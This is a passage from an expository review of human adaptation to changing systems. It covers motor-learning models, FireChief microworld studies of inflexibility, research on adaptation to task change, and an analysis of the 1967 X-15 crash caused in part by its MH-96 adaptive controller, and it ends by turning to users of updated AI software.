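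In the COIN model, spontaneous recovery happens because the person, after many reaches with the original push and only a few with the reversed one, soon comes to think that the original context is more likely and recalls its memory. To test this explanation against the two-state model, Heald and colleagues repeated the earlier procedure, but for one group of eight they brought back the original push for two reaches, shortly after the reaches along a fixed line had begun. With the 2006 parameters, the two-state model predicts that participants would counter 46% of the push after these two reaches but only 27% five reaches later, because the fast process forgets quickly. The participants' response instead recovered strongly and remained for the rest of the session, well over 100 reaches. When the researchers fitted both models to each participant, COIN fitted better for six of the eight people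 in this group and six of the eight in a group without the two extra pushes.

COIN can explain the earlier findings on learning rates in the same way. A push that a person has felt before seems more probable the second time, so she recalls the right memory sooner. Long practice with one push makes a switch to the opposite push seem less likely, so she learns it more slowly. When pushes come in long runs, she expects the current one to continue, so she expresses more of what she has just learned.

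The COIN model also implies that someone who meets new dynamics gradually may keep updating an old memory instead of creating another. In the model, this is why people return to normal more slowly after a gradual change than after an abrupt one. If the tank operator has slowly adjusted to limescale in the valve, she may have no separate memory of the clean valve to recall when someone descales it.

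Faster relearning by itself is weak evidence that people infer contexts. In *A context-free model of savings in motor learning*, Shahbazi, Codol and colleagues (2026) trained 40 artificial neural networks to control a simulated arm, first without a force, then with one, then without it again. In that last phase, the networks' movements returned almost exactly to normal. When the force came back, they made smaller initial errors than they had the first time and learned faster on average, although they had received no signal that identified the context.

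Shahbazi and colleagues traced the effect to a shift in the networks' activity before each movement, which remained after normal movement had returned. Pushing the activity further along this shift increased savings, and pushing it the other way reduced or abolished savings. Larger networks showed savings more reliably. About 80% of networks with 256 units did, but the proportion could fall nearly to chance with fewer than 32. This supports the idea that a large network has room to keep traces of an old task without disturbing the current one. The networks show that savings is possible without context inference, but because they needed thousands of rounds of training, they don't show that people relearn this way. *Modeling human visuomotor adaptation with a disturbance observer framework* describes another alternative, in which several processes also learn in parallel, but without calculating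 context probabilities as COIN does.

### Slower systems and sparser feedback

Feedback in the reaching experiments is almost immediate, as it is in the tracking experiments, and each person begins a new reach a few seconds later. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, 120 reaches took five to seven minutes. A plant operator who got one useful reading an hour would need more than five days to collect 130. Her readings would also be harder to interpret, because the effects of one adjustment might still be appearing when she made the next. Someone using updated software might use a changed function only once a week, and might not discover until much later that it had caused an error.

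Learning rates measured per reach also cannot simply be converted into rates per hour. Smith and colleagues cite studies in which motor memories changed little during rests of up to an hour but decayed when people kept moving without feedback on their errors. In simulations with COIN, *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution* treats a one-minute break as 15 reaches without feedback, so that uncertainty grows while the person waits. Neither the studies nor the simulations show what an operator would retain after a month of normal readings.

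The operator also has time to think between actions. She can look at records, ask a colleague or test the valve, which a person cannot do during a half-second reach. Her job may therefore depend less on automatic adaptation and more on deliberate reasoning about what has changed.

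## Microworlds whose rules change without warning

A fire chief has minutes to choose a strategy and see whether it works, whereas a reach towards a target is over within a second. Psychologists call it cognitive inflexibility when someone keeps using a strategy that has stopped working. They study it by letting people learn a simulated task, or microworld, and then changing its rules without telling them.

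### Four ways to fight a fire

In the microworld FireChief, a player has 260 seconds to protect a landscape of forest, clearings and property from spreading fires. She moves trucks and helicopters from square to square and orders them to drop water. Helicopters are three times as fast as trucks and cannot be destroyed by fire, but trucks carry twice as much water and can clear firebreaks. Clearing a square takes 2 seconds, and dropping water takes 4. The display shows the strength and direction of the wind. The fewer squares burn, the higher the player scores.

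In *Cognitive inflexibility and the development and use of strategies*, Cañas, Antolí and colleagues (2005) used the game to study how training affects flexibility. Each of the 72 participants played 24 trials. For the first 16, some repeated a single scenario in which they had two trucks and two helicopters, and a strong wind drove two neighbouring groups of fires east. Others trained on varied scenarios. The conditions then changed for the remaining eight trials.

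De Obeso Orendain and Wood, in *Cognitive Modeling of Strategies in Dynamic Tasks*, describe four main strategies in the recordings. The scores below come from people who trained on the constant scenario:

| Strategy | What the player does | Average score | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | Clears a connected firebreak, usually a line or semicircle, in the fire's path | 81.6 | 65% |
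| Non-Barrier | Clears scattered squares and drops water in between | 72.4 | 17% |
| Stop | Only drops water, close together and on the strongest fires | 92.0 | 2% |
| Follow | Only drops water, spread out and not on the strongest fires | 57.7 | 16% |

Stop has the highest average because of two people who used it extremely well from the start. Less proficient players tried it and soon gave it up, because water alone rarely stops a fire in such a strong wind. Barrier was the better choice for most players, and those who trained on the constant scenario used it more and more. A typical barrier covers 15 squares and takes about a minute to build.

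Choosing Barrier was only part of playing well. The four best players used it in 50 of their 64 training trials, and the four worst used it in 27. In those trials, the best players averaged 86.8 points and the worst averaged 70.9, slightly below the average for Non-Barrier. Both groups took about the same time to clear a square, but the worst players spent much less time moving a truck into position first. De Obeso Orendain and Wood conclude that the worst players often chose the wrong squares because they paid too little attention to where the fire was going.

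### When rigidity is costly

According to Cañas and colleagues, inflexibility harms a person's performance only when the change is relevant to her strategy. Suppose the wind turns north. A player who builds her usual barrier east of the fire will waste a minute, while a player who follows the flames with water can carry on much as before. If the water tanks start to leak instead, the player who relies on water will struggle, and the one who builds barriers will hardly be affected.

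As in NEWFIRE, a shift in the displayed wind is strictly a change of state, not of dynamics. But a player who has fought the same fire 16 times may no longer check the display, and if she doesn't, the shift is effectively a change in dynamics for her.

A researcher who wants to measure inflexibility therefore has to know each person's strategy. If 65% of players use Barrier and lose 20 points when the wind turns, while the others lose nothing, the average loss is 13 points, though no player lost that amount. The unaffected players may be just as inflexible, and may have lost nothing only because this particular change didn't affect their strategy.

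The 2005 experiment showed that the type of training affects flexibility. Constant training let people consolidate the strategy that worked best, and their scores rose reliably between the first four trials and the last four. It also left them less ready to change strategy. Whether the benefit outweighs this drawback depends on how often relevant changes occur. A crew that usually fights the same kind of fire gains from consolidating one method and is at a disadvantage only when a fire behaves differently.

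### Why a rewarded strategy persists

De Obeso Orendain and Wood built a simulated player to explain how people come to prefer a strategy. They used ACT-R, a general computer model of human thinking that also simulates how long it takes to look at a screen or move a mouse. The model follows if-then rules, such as "if the truck has arrived, clear the square". Each rule has a utility, a number that measures how valuable the rule has been. When several rules apply, the model uses the one with the highest utility. Each reward then moves the utility part of the way towards the size of the reward, using a form of the delta rule.

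Suppose the learning rate is 0.2 and applies once per trial, Barrier's utility starts at zero, Barrier earns a reward of 10 whenever it works, and an alternative strategy has a utility of 5. After 16 successful trials, Barrier's utility is 9.7. If a change in the wind then cuts the reward to 2, the utility falls to 8.2, 6.9, 6.0, 5.2 and 4.5, so the simulated player switches only after five bad trials. After only four successful trials, Barrier's utility would have been 5.9, and the player would have switched after two bad trials.

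Varied training shortens the delay further because other strategies also earn rewards. If Barrier has a utility of 7.5 and the alternative 7, a single bad trial makes the player switch. If the change doesn't affect Barrier, its reward stays at 10 and the player has no reason to abandon it, which matches the finding that only relevant changes expose inflexibility.

Under the delta rule, a utility also can't rise above the reward, so in this example the delay would be no longer after 160 successful trials than after 16. If people became steadily more rigid over years of constant practice, rewards alone could not explain it.

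The full model is more complicated because rewards arrive throughout a trial. De Obeso Orendain and Wood first tried a single reward at the end, and then rewards for completing larger steps such as a barrier. Neither worked well, because hundreds of rules could fire between rewards and each reward changed only the most recent ones. They had more success with rewards for individual commands. Moving a truck or clearing a square earned a fixed reward, dropping water earned more on a stronger fire, and failed commands and wasted time brought penalties. The final result of the trial changed only the utilities of the rules that select a strategy.

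This scheme suggests another reason for persistence. A player who builds a barrier in the wrong place still completes each move and clears each square, so she keeps receiving small rewards for work that no longer helps, and the bad result comes only at the end. A tank operator might likewise keep following a valve routine that she carries out perfectly, although it no longer gives the right water level.

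In 40 simulated runs of constant training, the model used Barrier in 66% of trials and averaged 81.1 points with it, almost exactly like the participants. It matched them less closely on the rarer strategies. For example, it used Stop in 11% of trials and averaged 71.3 points with it, while the participants used it in 2% and averaged 92.0. The correlation between the model's performance and the participants' was 0.54. De Obeso Orendain and Wood chose the reward scheme because it fitted the data best, so this agreement supports the scheme only moderately. They also gave the model all four strategies from the start, so it cannot explain how someone invents a new one after a change.

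De Obeso Orendain and Wood (2012), in *An account of cognitive flexibility and inflexibility for a complex dynamic task*, extended the approach to people with different training. How inflexible their model became depended on its training, and they again attribute this to rewards. De Obeso Orendain (2014), in *Cognitive modelling of complex problem solving behaviour*, presents a fuller version. All three works use the 2005 recordings. They show that rewards can produce the inflexibility seen in that experiment, but an independent test would need new players and a change the modellers had not seen.

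### Separating the loss from the recovery

Another group of researchers, mostly interested in people at work, studies who copes best with a change. In their task-change method, participants learn a task, and the experimenters then change its rules without warning. The researchers relate performance before and after the change to measures of ability or personality.

In *Adaptability to changing task contexts*, LePine, Colquitt and Erez (2000) gave 73 students 75 problems in a three-hour computer simulation. The rules for a correct decision changed after problems 25 and 50. Before the first change, cognitive ability was the only measured trait that helped explain who decided well. After the changes, individual differences mattered significantly more.

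An average over the problems after a change can hide two very different patterns. One person may lose a lot at first and recover quickly, while another loses little but hardly improves. Lang and Bliese (2009), in *General Mental Ability and Two Types of Adaptation to Unforeseen Change*, separate the two with a discontinuous growth model, which fits a learning curve with a break in it. A simple version is:

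score(t) = start + gain · t + loss · C(t) + extra gain · R(t)

Here t counts blocks of trials from 0. C is 0 before the change and 1 after it. R is 0 up to and including the first block after the change, then rises by 1 with each block. Lang and Bliese call the four components basal task performance, skill acquisition, transition adaptation and reacquisition adaptation.

Suppose two players each complete six blocks before a change and six after it. Both start at 50 points. Player A gains 4 points a block and player B gains 2. The change costs A 22 points and B 12, and after it both improve by 1 point a block more than before:

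| | Player A | Player B |
|---|---|---|
| Last block before the change | 70 | 60 |
| Next block, if nothing had changed | 74 | 62 |
| First block after the change | 52 | 50 |
| Last block | 77 | 65 |

The model measures a player's loss against the score she would have reached without the change, rather than her last score before it. If she was still improving quickly, her loss is therefore larger than the drop in her actual scores.

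Whether two people recover equally well can depend on how the analyst defines recovery. The last component, extra gain, counts only how much faster a person learns after the change than before it. A improves by 5 points a block after the change and B by only 3, but their extra gain is the same. If the analyst instead defined recovery as the whole rate of improvement after the change, A would come out ahead.

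### Why more able people can lose more

Lang and Bliese applied their model to people who faced an unforeseen change in a complex decision-making task. People with higher general mental ability had a larger immediate drop in performance. They found no evidence that ability was related to how well people relearned the task.

Intelligent people may lose more points after the change because they scored higher before it, not because they are more rigid. In the example, suppose the change made everything the players had learned useless, so that both fell back to 50 points. A would lose 24 points and B only 12, even though neither had kept using an old strategy. If higher ability helps people learn details of a task that the change then makes useless, it leads almost automatically to a larger loss.

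*General Mental Ability and Goal Type* instead connects the result to choking, or performing worse than expected, and proposes that the effect of ability after a change depends on the kind of goal a person is pursuing. It adds that the relationship may shift as people gain experience with unexpected changes. A study could compare the explanations by looking at people of different ability who had reached the same level of performance before the change. If the more able people still lost more, having more to lose could not be the whole reason.

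The result can also be reconciled with LePine and colleagues' finding that individual differences mattered more after a change. In the example, A leads B by an average of 5 points before the change and 7 points after it, even though A's immediate loss is almost twice B's. A's lead nearly disappears in the first block after the change, but she learns faster and soon rebuilds it. A study that averages over many problems will mainly measure the rebuilt lead. Nobody has shown that this happened in the two experiments.

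Teams with more able members also performed better after an unforeseen change in LePine's (2003) study of 73 teams, *Team adaptation and postchange performance*. So did teams whose members were more open to experience, strove harder for achievement and scored lower on the personality trait of dependability. These teams had reorganised their members' roles more effectively, which statistically accounted for their advantage.

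*Adaptation of teams in response to unforeseen change* reports a three-hour experiment with 64 teams of three. Halfway through, a communications channel began to deteriorate, and the teams had to find another way to share the work. Teams with more able members again adapted better. The change affected communication between team members, and a team could do well by rearranging who did what, even if nobody relearned how the task behaved.

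A 2020 meta-analysis collected 133 correlations between cognitive ability and adaptation from 47 samples. It separates self-reports, other people's ratings and objective scores, but not the immediate loss and the recovery. The overall correlation could therefore be positive even if more able people had a larger immediate loss, for the same reason as in the example.

Traits other than ability probably matter too. In *Predicting real-time adaptive performance in a dynamic decision-making context*, Good (2014) used performance tests, self-reports and ratings by others to measure what he calls cognitive agility, a combination of flexibility, openness and focused attention. Agility helped predict scores in Networked Fire Chief, a later version of FireChief, even after accounting for general intelligence. But the outcome was a total score, so a person could have done well by learning the game quickly,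 without being especially good at handling a change.

The FireChief results suggest why the link between ability and performance loss might vary from study to study. If able people find the most effective strategy sooner, they will be hurt most by a change that ruins it and unaffected by one that ruins a poorer strategy. The sign of the correlation could then depend on what the experimenters changed. Jundt's dissertation on adaptability notes that earlier work paid little attention to the different ways a task can change.

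### Varied practice

If constant practice makes people less flexible, varied practice should help. The clearest figures come from *Transfer effects of varied practice and adaptation to changes*, in which Seow, Betts and Anderson had 80 people steer a spaceship through a frictionless track in three-minute games. Players earned 25 points for each section of track and lost 100 for each crash. The researchers changed the thrust (how much the ship sped up while the player held down a key), which is equivalent to the gain in the tracking experiments.

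Everyone played 32 training games, then eight test games at medium thrust, which was new to all of them. Two groups had trained at only one thrust level, low or high, while two others had alternated between low and high in blocks of eight games. In the test, players who had alternated scored about 265 points more per game than those who had trained at one level, roughly the value of ten or eleven extra sections of track. The standard error was 103 points, so the true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 470 points.

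Medium thrust was exactly halfway between the two levels in the varied training, so players who knew how the ship behaved at both could look for a setting in between. The experiment does not show whether they would also cope better with a thrust higher than any they had met. The sample was also selective, because another 66 people finished the first session but did not qualify for the second. They had been inactive too often or had shown too little skill or improvement.

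In the main analysis, players whose last training block was at high thrust also scored about 270 points higher in the test than those whose last block was at low thrust. During training, scores usually fell from one game to the next when thrust increased and rose when it decreased. Seow and colleagues estimate a drop of about 190 points for each one-level increase.

Part of this drop may occur because a ship with high thrust is harder to fly, in which case even a player who adapted instantly would score less with it. The same problem affects any estimate of the immediate loss after a change, including the one in the discontinuous growth model. The comparison between varied and constant training avoids this problem because everyone flew the same ship in the test.

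Seow and colleagues also tried to simulate the players with ACT-R, adding a module that searches for good settings of speed, aim and timing. They compared versions that gave all past experience equal weight with versions that discounted it by this factor:

weight = 0.995^(age in seconds)

At this rate, an experience loses half its weight in a little over two minutes. In a model that could also slow the ship when it went too fast, discounting improved the match with human players on all four measures: points, sections cleared, crashes and speed. In a model that could not deliberately slow the ship, discounting improved the match on points and crashes but worsened it on sections cleared and speed.

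Such rapid forgetting would help people adapt to a new thrust, but it would leave little basis for savings. After a 24-minute block of eight games, the previous block would have less than a thousandth of its original weight in the search for good settings. When the thrust changed, the simulated players also changed their speed more than real players did. People may have tried to keep the ship within a familiar range of speeds, even if another speed would have earned more points.

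It is harder to show that varied practice makes people better at handling systems in general. Kretzschmar and Süß, in *A study on the training of complex problem solving competence*, tested psychologist Dietrich Dörner's proposal that experience with very different problems teaches people general methods for solving them. Students in the training group worked at home for about six and a half hours on five microworlds, including a power station, a publishing house and Networked Fire Chief. They received no advice or feedback beyond what the simulations showed. They and an untrained control group then tackled a microworld that was new to both groups.

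The trained students were better at finding out how the new system worked, but no better at controlling it. In the tracking experiments' terms, practice seems to have helped with identification but not modification. Kretzschmar and Süß assigned students to the groups at random, which makes the comparison stronger than most in this field. But only 110 of the 159 students finished, and they had scored better on some cognitive tests than those who dropped out. The sixth microworld was also a new system rather than a familiar one that had changed, so the trained students had no old habits to overcome.

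### Stopping to reflect

A quicker method is to make people stop and question what they are doing. *Improving dynamic decision making through training and self-reflection* (Donovan, Güss and Naslund, 2015) describes an earlier experiment in which people fought simulated fires. During a break, some participants answered three questions: which parts of the game they understood, which parts they did not, and what they would do differently afterwards. They then did better than people who received no questions and people who spent the break on an unrelated task, so a rest alone does not explain the improvement.

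Donovan and colleagues gave graduate business students a ten-minute lesson on the steps of decision making, along with three questions to use while they ran a simulated chocolate company. A second group ran the company without the lesson. The trained students performed better overall and responded more appropriately to changes in the market. Those who scored low on a self-reflection questionnaire benefited most.

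The experiment, with about 65 students, is weaker evidence than the result suggests. The two groups were sections of the same course, and the researchers did not assign students to them at random. One of the market changes, a competitor's advertising campaign, was also announced on the screen, so students had to decide how to respond to it but did not have to discover it. Reflection might be more useful against hidden changes, since a person who regularly asks what she does not understand has a chance to notice that an old explanation no longer fits. But a pilot whose stability system has just failed does not have time to reflect.

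### Practising with changed rules

The most direct form of training is to expose people to rule changes. *Serious Gaming Design for Adaptability Training of Military Personnel* describes a game built for this purpose at the Dutch research organisation TNO. The player commands a unit that must rescue civilians from an army of robots. She makes 21 decisions and gradually discovers how the robots and gun turrets behave. Then a solar storm strikes. She isn't told that the storm has changed the rules, so she has to work this out from the results of her choices.

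The designers tested the game on twelve game-design students, but one student's data were lost. In the first test after the turrets' behaviour changed, 27% of the players chose the answers that fit the new rule, and in the next test 63% did. For the robots, the figure rose from 32% to 68%, but the two tests covered different rules, one about what each kind of robot does and the other about its weaknesses. The second rule may have been easier to work out.

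Eleven of the twelve students said afterwards that they had noticed a change, and most found it obvious. Yet about a third of the answers in the later tests were still wrong. Like the pilots who noticed a problem but did not think of ice, the students could tell that something had changed before they knew what to do about it.

The pilot study was meant to check the game's design and had no comparison group. The players clearly learned some of the new rules, but that does not mean they became more adaptable. To find out, researchers would have to train one group with rule changes and another without, then change the rules of a different task that both groups had already learned.

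## The X-15 crash of 1967 and pilots flying with adaptive controllers

An adaptive controller is meant to keep an aircraft's response constant as conditions change, so that the pilot has less to relearn. NASA and the US Air Force tested this idea in the 1960s on the X-15, a rocket plane that could climb above most of the atmosphere within three minutes of its launch from a B-52 bomber. On 15 November 1967, the one X-15 with an adaptive controller broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) call it the only aerospace flight accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with such a controller.

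### How the MH-96 set its gain

The X-15's tail surfaces steered it by deflecting air, so they had less effect where the air was thin. The controller, Honeywell's MH-96, was meant to compensate for this. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the pilot's stick commanded a rate of rotation. The MH-96 calculated how the aircraft should approach that rate, with a time constant of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. It then moved the tail to reduce any difference:

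tail movement = gain × (desired rate − actual rate)

If each degree of tail deflection accelerates the roll by 20 degrees per second squared and the gain is 0.25, their product is 5 per second, and an error in roll rate shrinks by almost two thirds in a fifth of a second. If thinner air halves the effect of each degree of deflection, doubling the gain to 0.5 produces the same response.

The MH-96 did not measure the air to find the right gain. It raised the gain until the control loop was on the verge of oscillating, which is called the critical gain. A filter picked out the frequency of that oscillation, and a circuit compared its strength with a fixed limit:

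gain signal = strength of the filtered oscillation − limit

A positive signal lowered the gain and a negative one raised it. The rule therefore worked reliably only if any oscillation at this frequency came from too high a gain and such an oscillation always got through the filter, but neither was guaranteed.

Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own movements also contain that frequency, and they could lower the gain when it was not too high. A large, slow signal could have the opposite effect by driving the electronics to their limits. If a circuit that can't pass more than 10 units receives a steady 12 with a ripple of 1 on top, its output stays at 10 and the ripple disappears. The gain then keeps rising even though the loop is already oscillating.

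### What pilots gained, and what they could no longer feel

In most phases of flight, pilots did not rate the adaptive X-15 much better than the other two. The fixed-gain systems in those aircraft already damped oscillations well enough, and pilots rarely think about how far they move the stick. The adaptive system's advantage was in leaving and re-entering the atmosphere. During re-entry, the aircraft's oscillations changed frequency so quickly that a pilot could easily make them worse by trying to damp them by hand. The MH-96 usually removed them before the air became dense. It also let the pilot use one stick to control both the tail surfaces and the small rocket thrusters that turned the aircraft where there was too little air.

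In a simulator, NASA engineers changed the X-15's stability until no pilot could fly it unaided. With the MH-96 adaptive controller on, pilots still found the handling acceptable.

This tolerance also hid changes from the pilot, much as a fixed autopilot does. In 65 flights, the system had two persistent failures that affected its performance, and pilots noticed only one of them. Technicians found eight other component failures on the ground. Pilots also lost the small trim changes that normally confirm the landing gear or flaps have moved.

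In *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, Thompson and Welsh attribute most of the unusual handling to the stick commanding a rate, which a non-adaptive controller can also provide. As a conventional aircraft slows, its nose tends to drop and the pilot has to pull harder. The adaptive X-15 held its attitude and felt "completely solid" until it lost control. Pilots learned to work around this when landing by setting a slight nose-down command in advance, so they had something to pull against. They tended to distrust the system at first and appreciate it with experience, although some lost confidence again after it caused them trouble.

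### Flight 3-65-97

Adams was due to climb to about 250,000 feet and carry out several experiments. The times below come from *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr.

| Time after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 min 0 s | An experiment in a wingtip pod disturbs the aircraft's electrical system |
| 1 min 21 s | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights |
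| 1 min 27 s | He switches the main attitude display to a different mode |
| 1 min 33 s | He begins a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre; the heading starts to drift |
| 2 min 21 s | He reports losing the pitch and roll dampers |
| 2 min 58 s | He changes to the left-hand stick, which controls the thrusters directly |
| 3 min 32 s | He says the aircraft seems "squirrelly" |
| 3 min 54 s | He reports a spin |
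| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft comes out of the spin in an inverted dive |
| 4 min 30 s | The tail surfaces begin to oscillate |
| 4 min 47 s | The aircraft starts to break up |

The electrical noise repeatedly pushed the gain below its critical value. In dense air this would have mattered little, because the X-15 handled acceptably even at minimum gain. But the MH-96 also used the gain to control the thrusters, arming them when the average gain rose above 90% of its maximum and disarming them when it fell below 60%. Because the noise held the gain down, the thrusters were off for most of the time above the atmosphere.

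No light or gauge showed Adams that the thrusters were off. When they first disarmed, the tail surfaces still worked well enough to hide the loss. Thompson and Welsh report that the thrusters had just rearmed each time he was later scheduled to perform a manoeuvre, so the aircraft responded. Its responses wrongly suggested to him that the system was working.

The aircraft was already 15 degrees off its heading at its peak altitude of 266,000 feet. Adams could have corrected this with the left-hand stick, but instead he turned the aircraft further away. The main attitude display had a normal mode and a precision mode that pilots used only occasionally. According to Barshi and colleagues, his movements were consistent with reading the display as if it were in the normal mode. Within about 30 seconds after the drift resumed, he was descending sideways, and the aircraft entered a spin at about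 five times the speed of sound.

NASA's *Michael J. Adams*, a biography of the pilot, explains that the control room could not monitor the aircraft's heading. Shortly before the spin, the flight controller told Adams that he was a little high but in "real good shape". The ground team had other signs of trouble, including erratic data from the aircraft and Adams's reports of warning lights. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had ended the mission when these signs appeared.

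There was no recommended way to recover an X-15 from a spin. Adams held the controls against the spin, and the aircraft recovered at about 120,000 feet through some combination of his inputs and its natural stability. He was upside down and diving steeply, but he still had a good chance of levelling out.

### Why the gain failed to fall

During the spin, the MH-96's gains rose to their maximum because large stick commands and fast rotation masked the signals that normally reduced them. The pitch gain should have dropped as the aircraft fell into denser air, where its tail became more effective. It did not, and the horizontal tail surfaces began swinging through 20 degrees at their top speed of 26 degrees a second, completing a full cycle about every second and a half.

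When an actuator is saturated, meaning it can't move any faster, its response is smaller and later than commanded. If the controller commands a swing of 20 degrees to each side at the same frequency, the tail would have to reach 82 degrees a second to follow. At its limit of 26 degrees a second, it swings only 10 degrees to each side and lags the command by 60° of the cycle, or about a quarter of a second. That lag is almost as large as the 67° phase margin of the skilled K/s operator in the earlier tracking example. If a higher gain doubles the command, the tail moves no faster and its lag grows to about 76°.

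The X-15 used the same two surfaces for pitch and roll, so the pitch oscillation also took away control of roll. NASA had seen a milder form of this on two earlier flights. On one, a fairly modest pitch command at maximum gain started it, and the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. On Adams's flight, the oscillation continued for 17 seconds, until the forces exceeded what the aircraft's structure could bear.

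### What investigators had to infer

Recorded data and radio messages show the disturbance, the low gains, the heading error and the final oscillation. Why Adams acted as he did is less certain. The accident board believed his instruments had shown the heading accurately, and attributed his failure to notice the deviation to distraction, a misread display and possibly vertigo. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected him during the climb or the planned manoeuvres. They put more weight on an aircraft he could not reliably control, a display with two meanings and a very high workload. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) likewise conclude in *The X-15 3-65 Accident* that the electrical, control and instrument failures affected his decisions.

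It is also uncertain what kept the pitch gain high after the spin. Thompson and Welsh could not say whether the commands responsible came from the pilot or the system. Barshi and colleagues infer that Adams forgot to disengage the MH-96 when he changed sticks, and think that disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation. But nothing in the cockpit showed him that the gain was too high, and by then he was under severe acceleration. The controller contributed to both stages of the accident, first by switching off the thrusters and then by oscillating, but it was not the only cause of either.

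### A modern controller in the same aircraft

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) ask whether a modern adaptive controller could have saved the aircraft. Their earlier conference paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, describes a simulation of the aircraft and the MH-96 that represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface, 80 seconds into the flight.

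With the MH-96, the simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a spin. The adaptive gain also began to oscillate. However, the simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking, and the simulated aircraft never recovered from the spin.

The replacement starts from a conventional controller with settings for ten points along the planned flight. An adaptive part then adjusts further parameters to bring the aircraft's response back to that of a reference model, a calculation of how the aircraft should behave. Engineers call this model reference adaptive control. In simplified form, each parameter changes according to:

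rate of change = −learning rate × current state × (total error − error due to saturation)

The subtraction keeps the controller from misestimating an actuator's effect when the actuator reaches its limit. Suppose limescale has cut the effect of each turn of the village tank's valve from 2 cm to 1.6 cm, and the controller commands ten turns when the valve can open only eight. The valve adds 12.8 cm of water instead of the expected 20 cm. A controller that ignores the limit will divide by ten turns and estimate only 1.28 cm per turn. Accounting for the limit attributes 4 cm of the 7.2 cm shortfall to the two missing turns. The remaining 3.2 cm, spread over eight turns, is a loss of 0.4 cm per turn, which gives the correct figure of 1.6 cm. The MH-96 had no equivalent correction. It adjusted its gain only according to the strength of an oscillation, and saturation could hide that oscillation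 or keep it going.

In the simulated failure, the new controller kept the aircraft stable and close to its planned path, although the aircraft's actuators were at or near their limits for long periods. The simulation can't support Dydek and colleagues' conclusion that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with modern controllers. There is no evidence that Adams lost 80% of one tail surface, as in the simulated failure, and the model has no thrusters, even though the noise did most of its harm by disarming them. The simulation also replaces the pilot with a simple control rule that follows a planned altitude and speed, which leaves out the possibility of a pilot misreading a display.

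The new controller also accounts for limits on how far a surface can move, but Adams's tail surfaces were oscillating at their maximum speed, which is a limit on rate. In *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019), Gaudio, Annaswamy and colleagues later designed a controller that accounts for both kinds of limit.

### When the pilot adapts too

NASA had the accident restudied alongside flight tests of an adaptive controller for its Space Launch System rocket (NASA, 2015). It had already tested adaptive controllers with pilots in modified fighter aircraft. In one of them, the NF-15B, engineers simulated a jammed tail surface while pilots flew in formation, with and without a neural network that adjusted the controls. John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes reported in 2007 that adaptation generally improved the pitch response, but that pilots tended to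 get into roll oscillations.

Results from an F/A-18, published in 2011, were more favourable. Pilots rated its handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). Ratings from about 1 to 3 count as Level 1, or satisfactory, and those from about 4 to 6 as Level 2, meaning the pilot has to compensate for deficiencies. When a simulated failure made roll commands also disturb the pitch, the handling was Level 2 with a non-adaptive controller and Level 1 with the most complex of three adaptive ones. Only two pilots took part, too few to show how pilots in general would respond.

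Tansel Yucelen, Yildiray Yildiz and colleagues have studied mathematically why a controller that is stable by itself can become unstable with a pilot. They combine model reference adaptive control with a pilot model that includes a reaction delay. Even if the controller makes the aircraft match its reference model perfectly, the pilot still has to fly an aircraft that behaves like that model, so the designer has to choose a reference model that a person with a realistic delay can control.

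A simple case shows the limit. Suppose the reference model is a K/s element, and the pilot moves the stick in proportion to the error after a delay of τ seconds. If p is the strength of her corrections and b is the aircraft's response to the stick, the loop is stable only if

p × b < π / (2τ)

For a delay of 0.4 seconds, the limit is 3.9 per second, so a pilot who corrects at 2.5 per second is safely below it. If a failure halves b, she can double p to bring the product back to 2.5. But when the adaptive controller then restores b, the product rises to 5, and she starts an oscillation that repeats about every 1.5 seconds and almost doubles in size each time. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the limit would be 7.9 and the loop would remain stable, though with less margin than at 2.5. The same double correction made the village tank's level rise, but here the delay turns it into a growing oscillation.

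The pilot can avoid it by reducing her corrections again as b recovers. She is less likely to need to do this if the controller adapts before she does. People in the tracking experiments often adjusted within one to three seconds, so the controller has little time to adapt first. At NASA, Anna Trujillo and Irene Gregory used a flight simulator to vary how long a controller took to adapt after a failure. In their 2013 experiment, pilots flew more accurately and gave better controllability ratings with an adaptive controller, and an adaptation time of three seconds helped most. In a follow-up, slower adaptation led to larger errors and more stick movement, and Trujillo and Gregory recommended that controllers adapt as fast as possible.

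That advice has a drawback, because a controller that adjusts quickly after a failure may also react quickly to noise, as the MH-96 did. Such a controller is probably better suited to abrupt failures, which are easy to distinguish from noise, than to slow changes such as ice building up on a wing.

### Showing the pilot how much control is left

Fast adaptation also doesn't show the pilot how close the controller is to its limits. An aircraft can seem normal while its controller is using most of the available tail movement to compensate for damage. Annaswamy, Yildiz and colleagues call the remaining movement "capacity for maneuver" and propose that the autopilot report it to the pilot.

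In their 2013 experiment, Trujillo and Gregory tested displays that showed pilots how much of the safe range a manoeuvre was using. With the displays, altitude errors and mental effort increased and controllability ratings fell slightly, although the controller's adaptation time had a much larger effect. They thought that better awareness of the aircraft's condition might still justify the extra effort. To test that, an experiment would have to include failures that leave too little control for the planned manoeuvre, and measure whether pilots with the display choose a gentler one in time. A simpler indicator, showing that the thrusters had disarmed, might have helped Adams more.

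## AI systems that are updated while people rely on them

The MH-96 adjusted its gain throughout a flight, but most AI systems change in larger steps, when a developer replaces one version with another. By then, users may have spent months learning where the old version goes wrong. Someone who knows that a translation program garbles idioms, for example, will check the idioms and skim the rest. An update can make this internal model of the program obsolete, even if the new version makes fewer mistakes.

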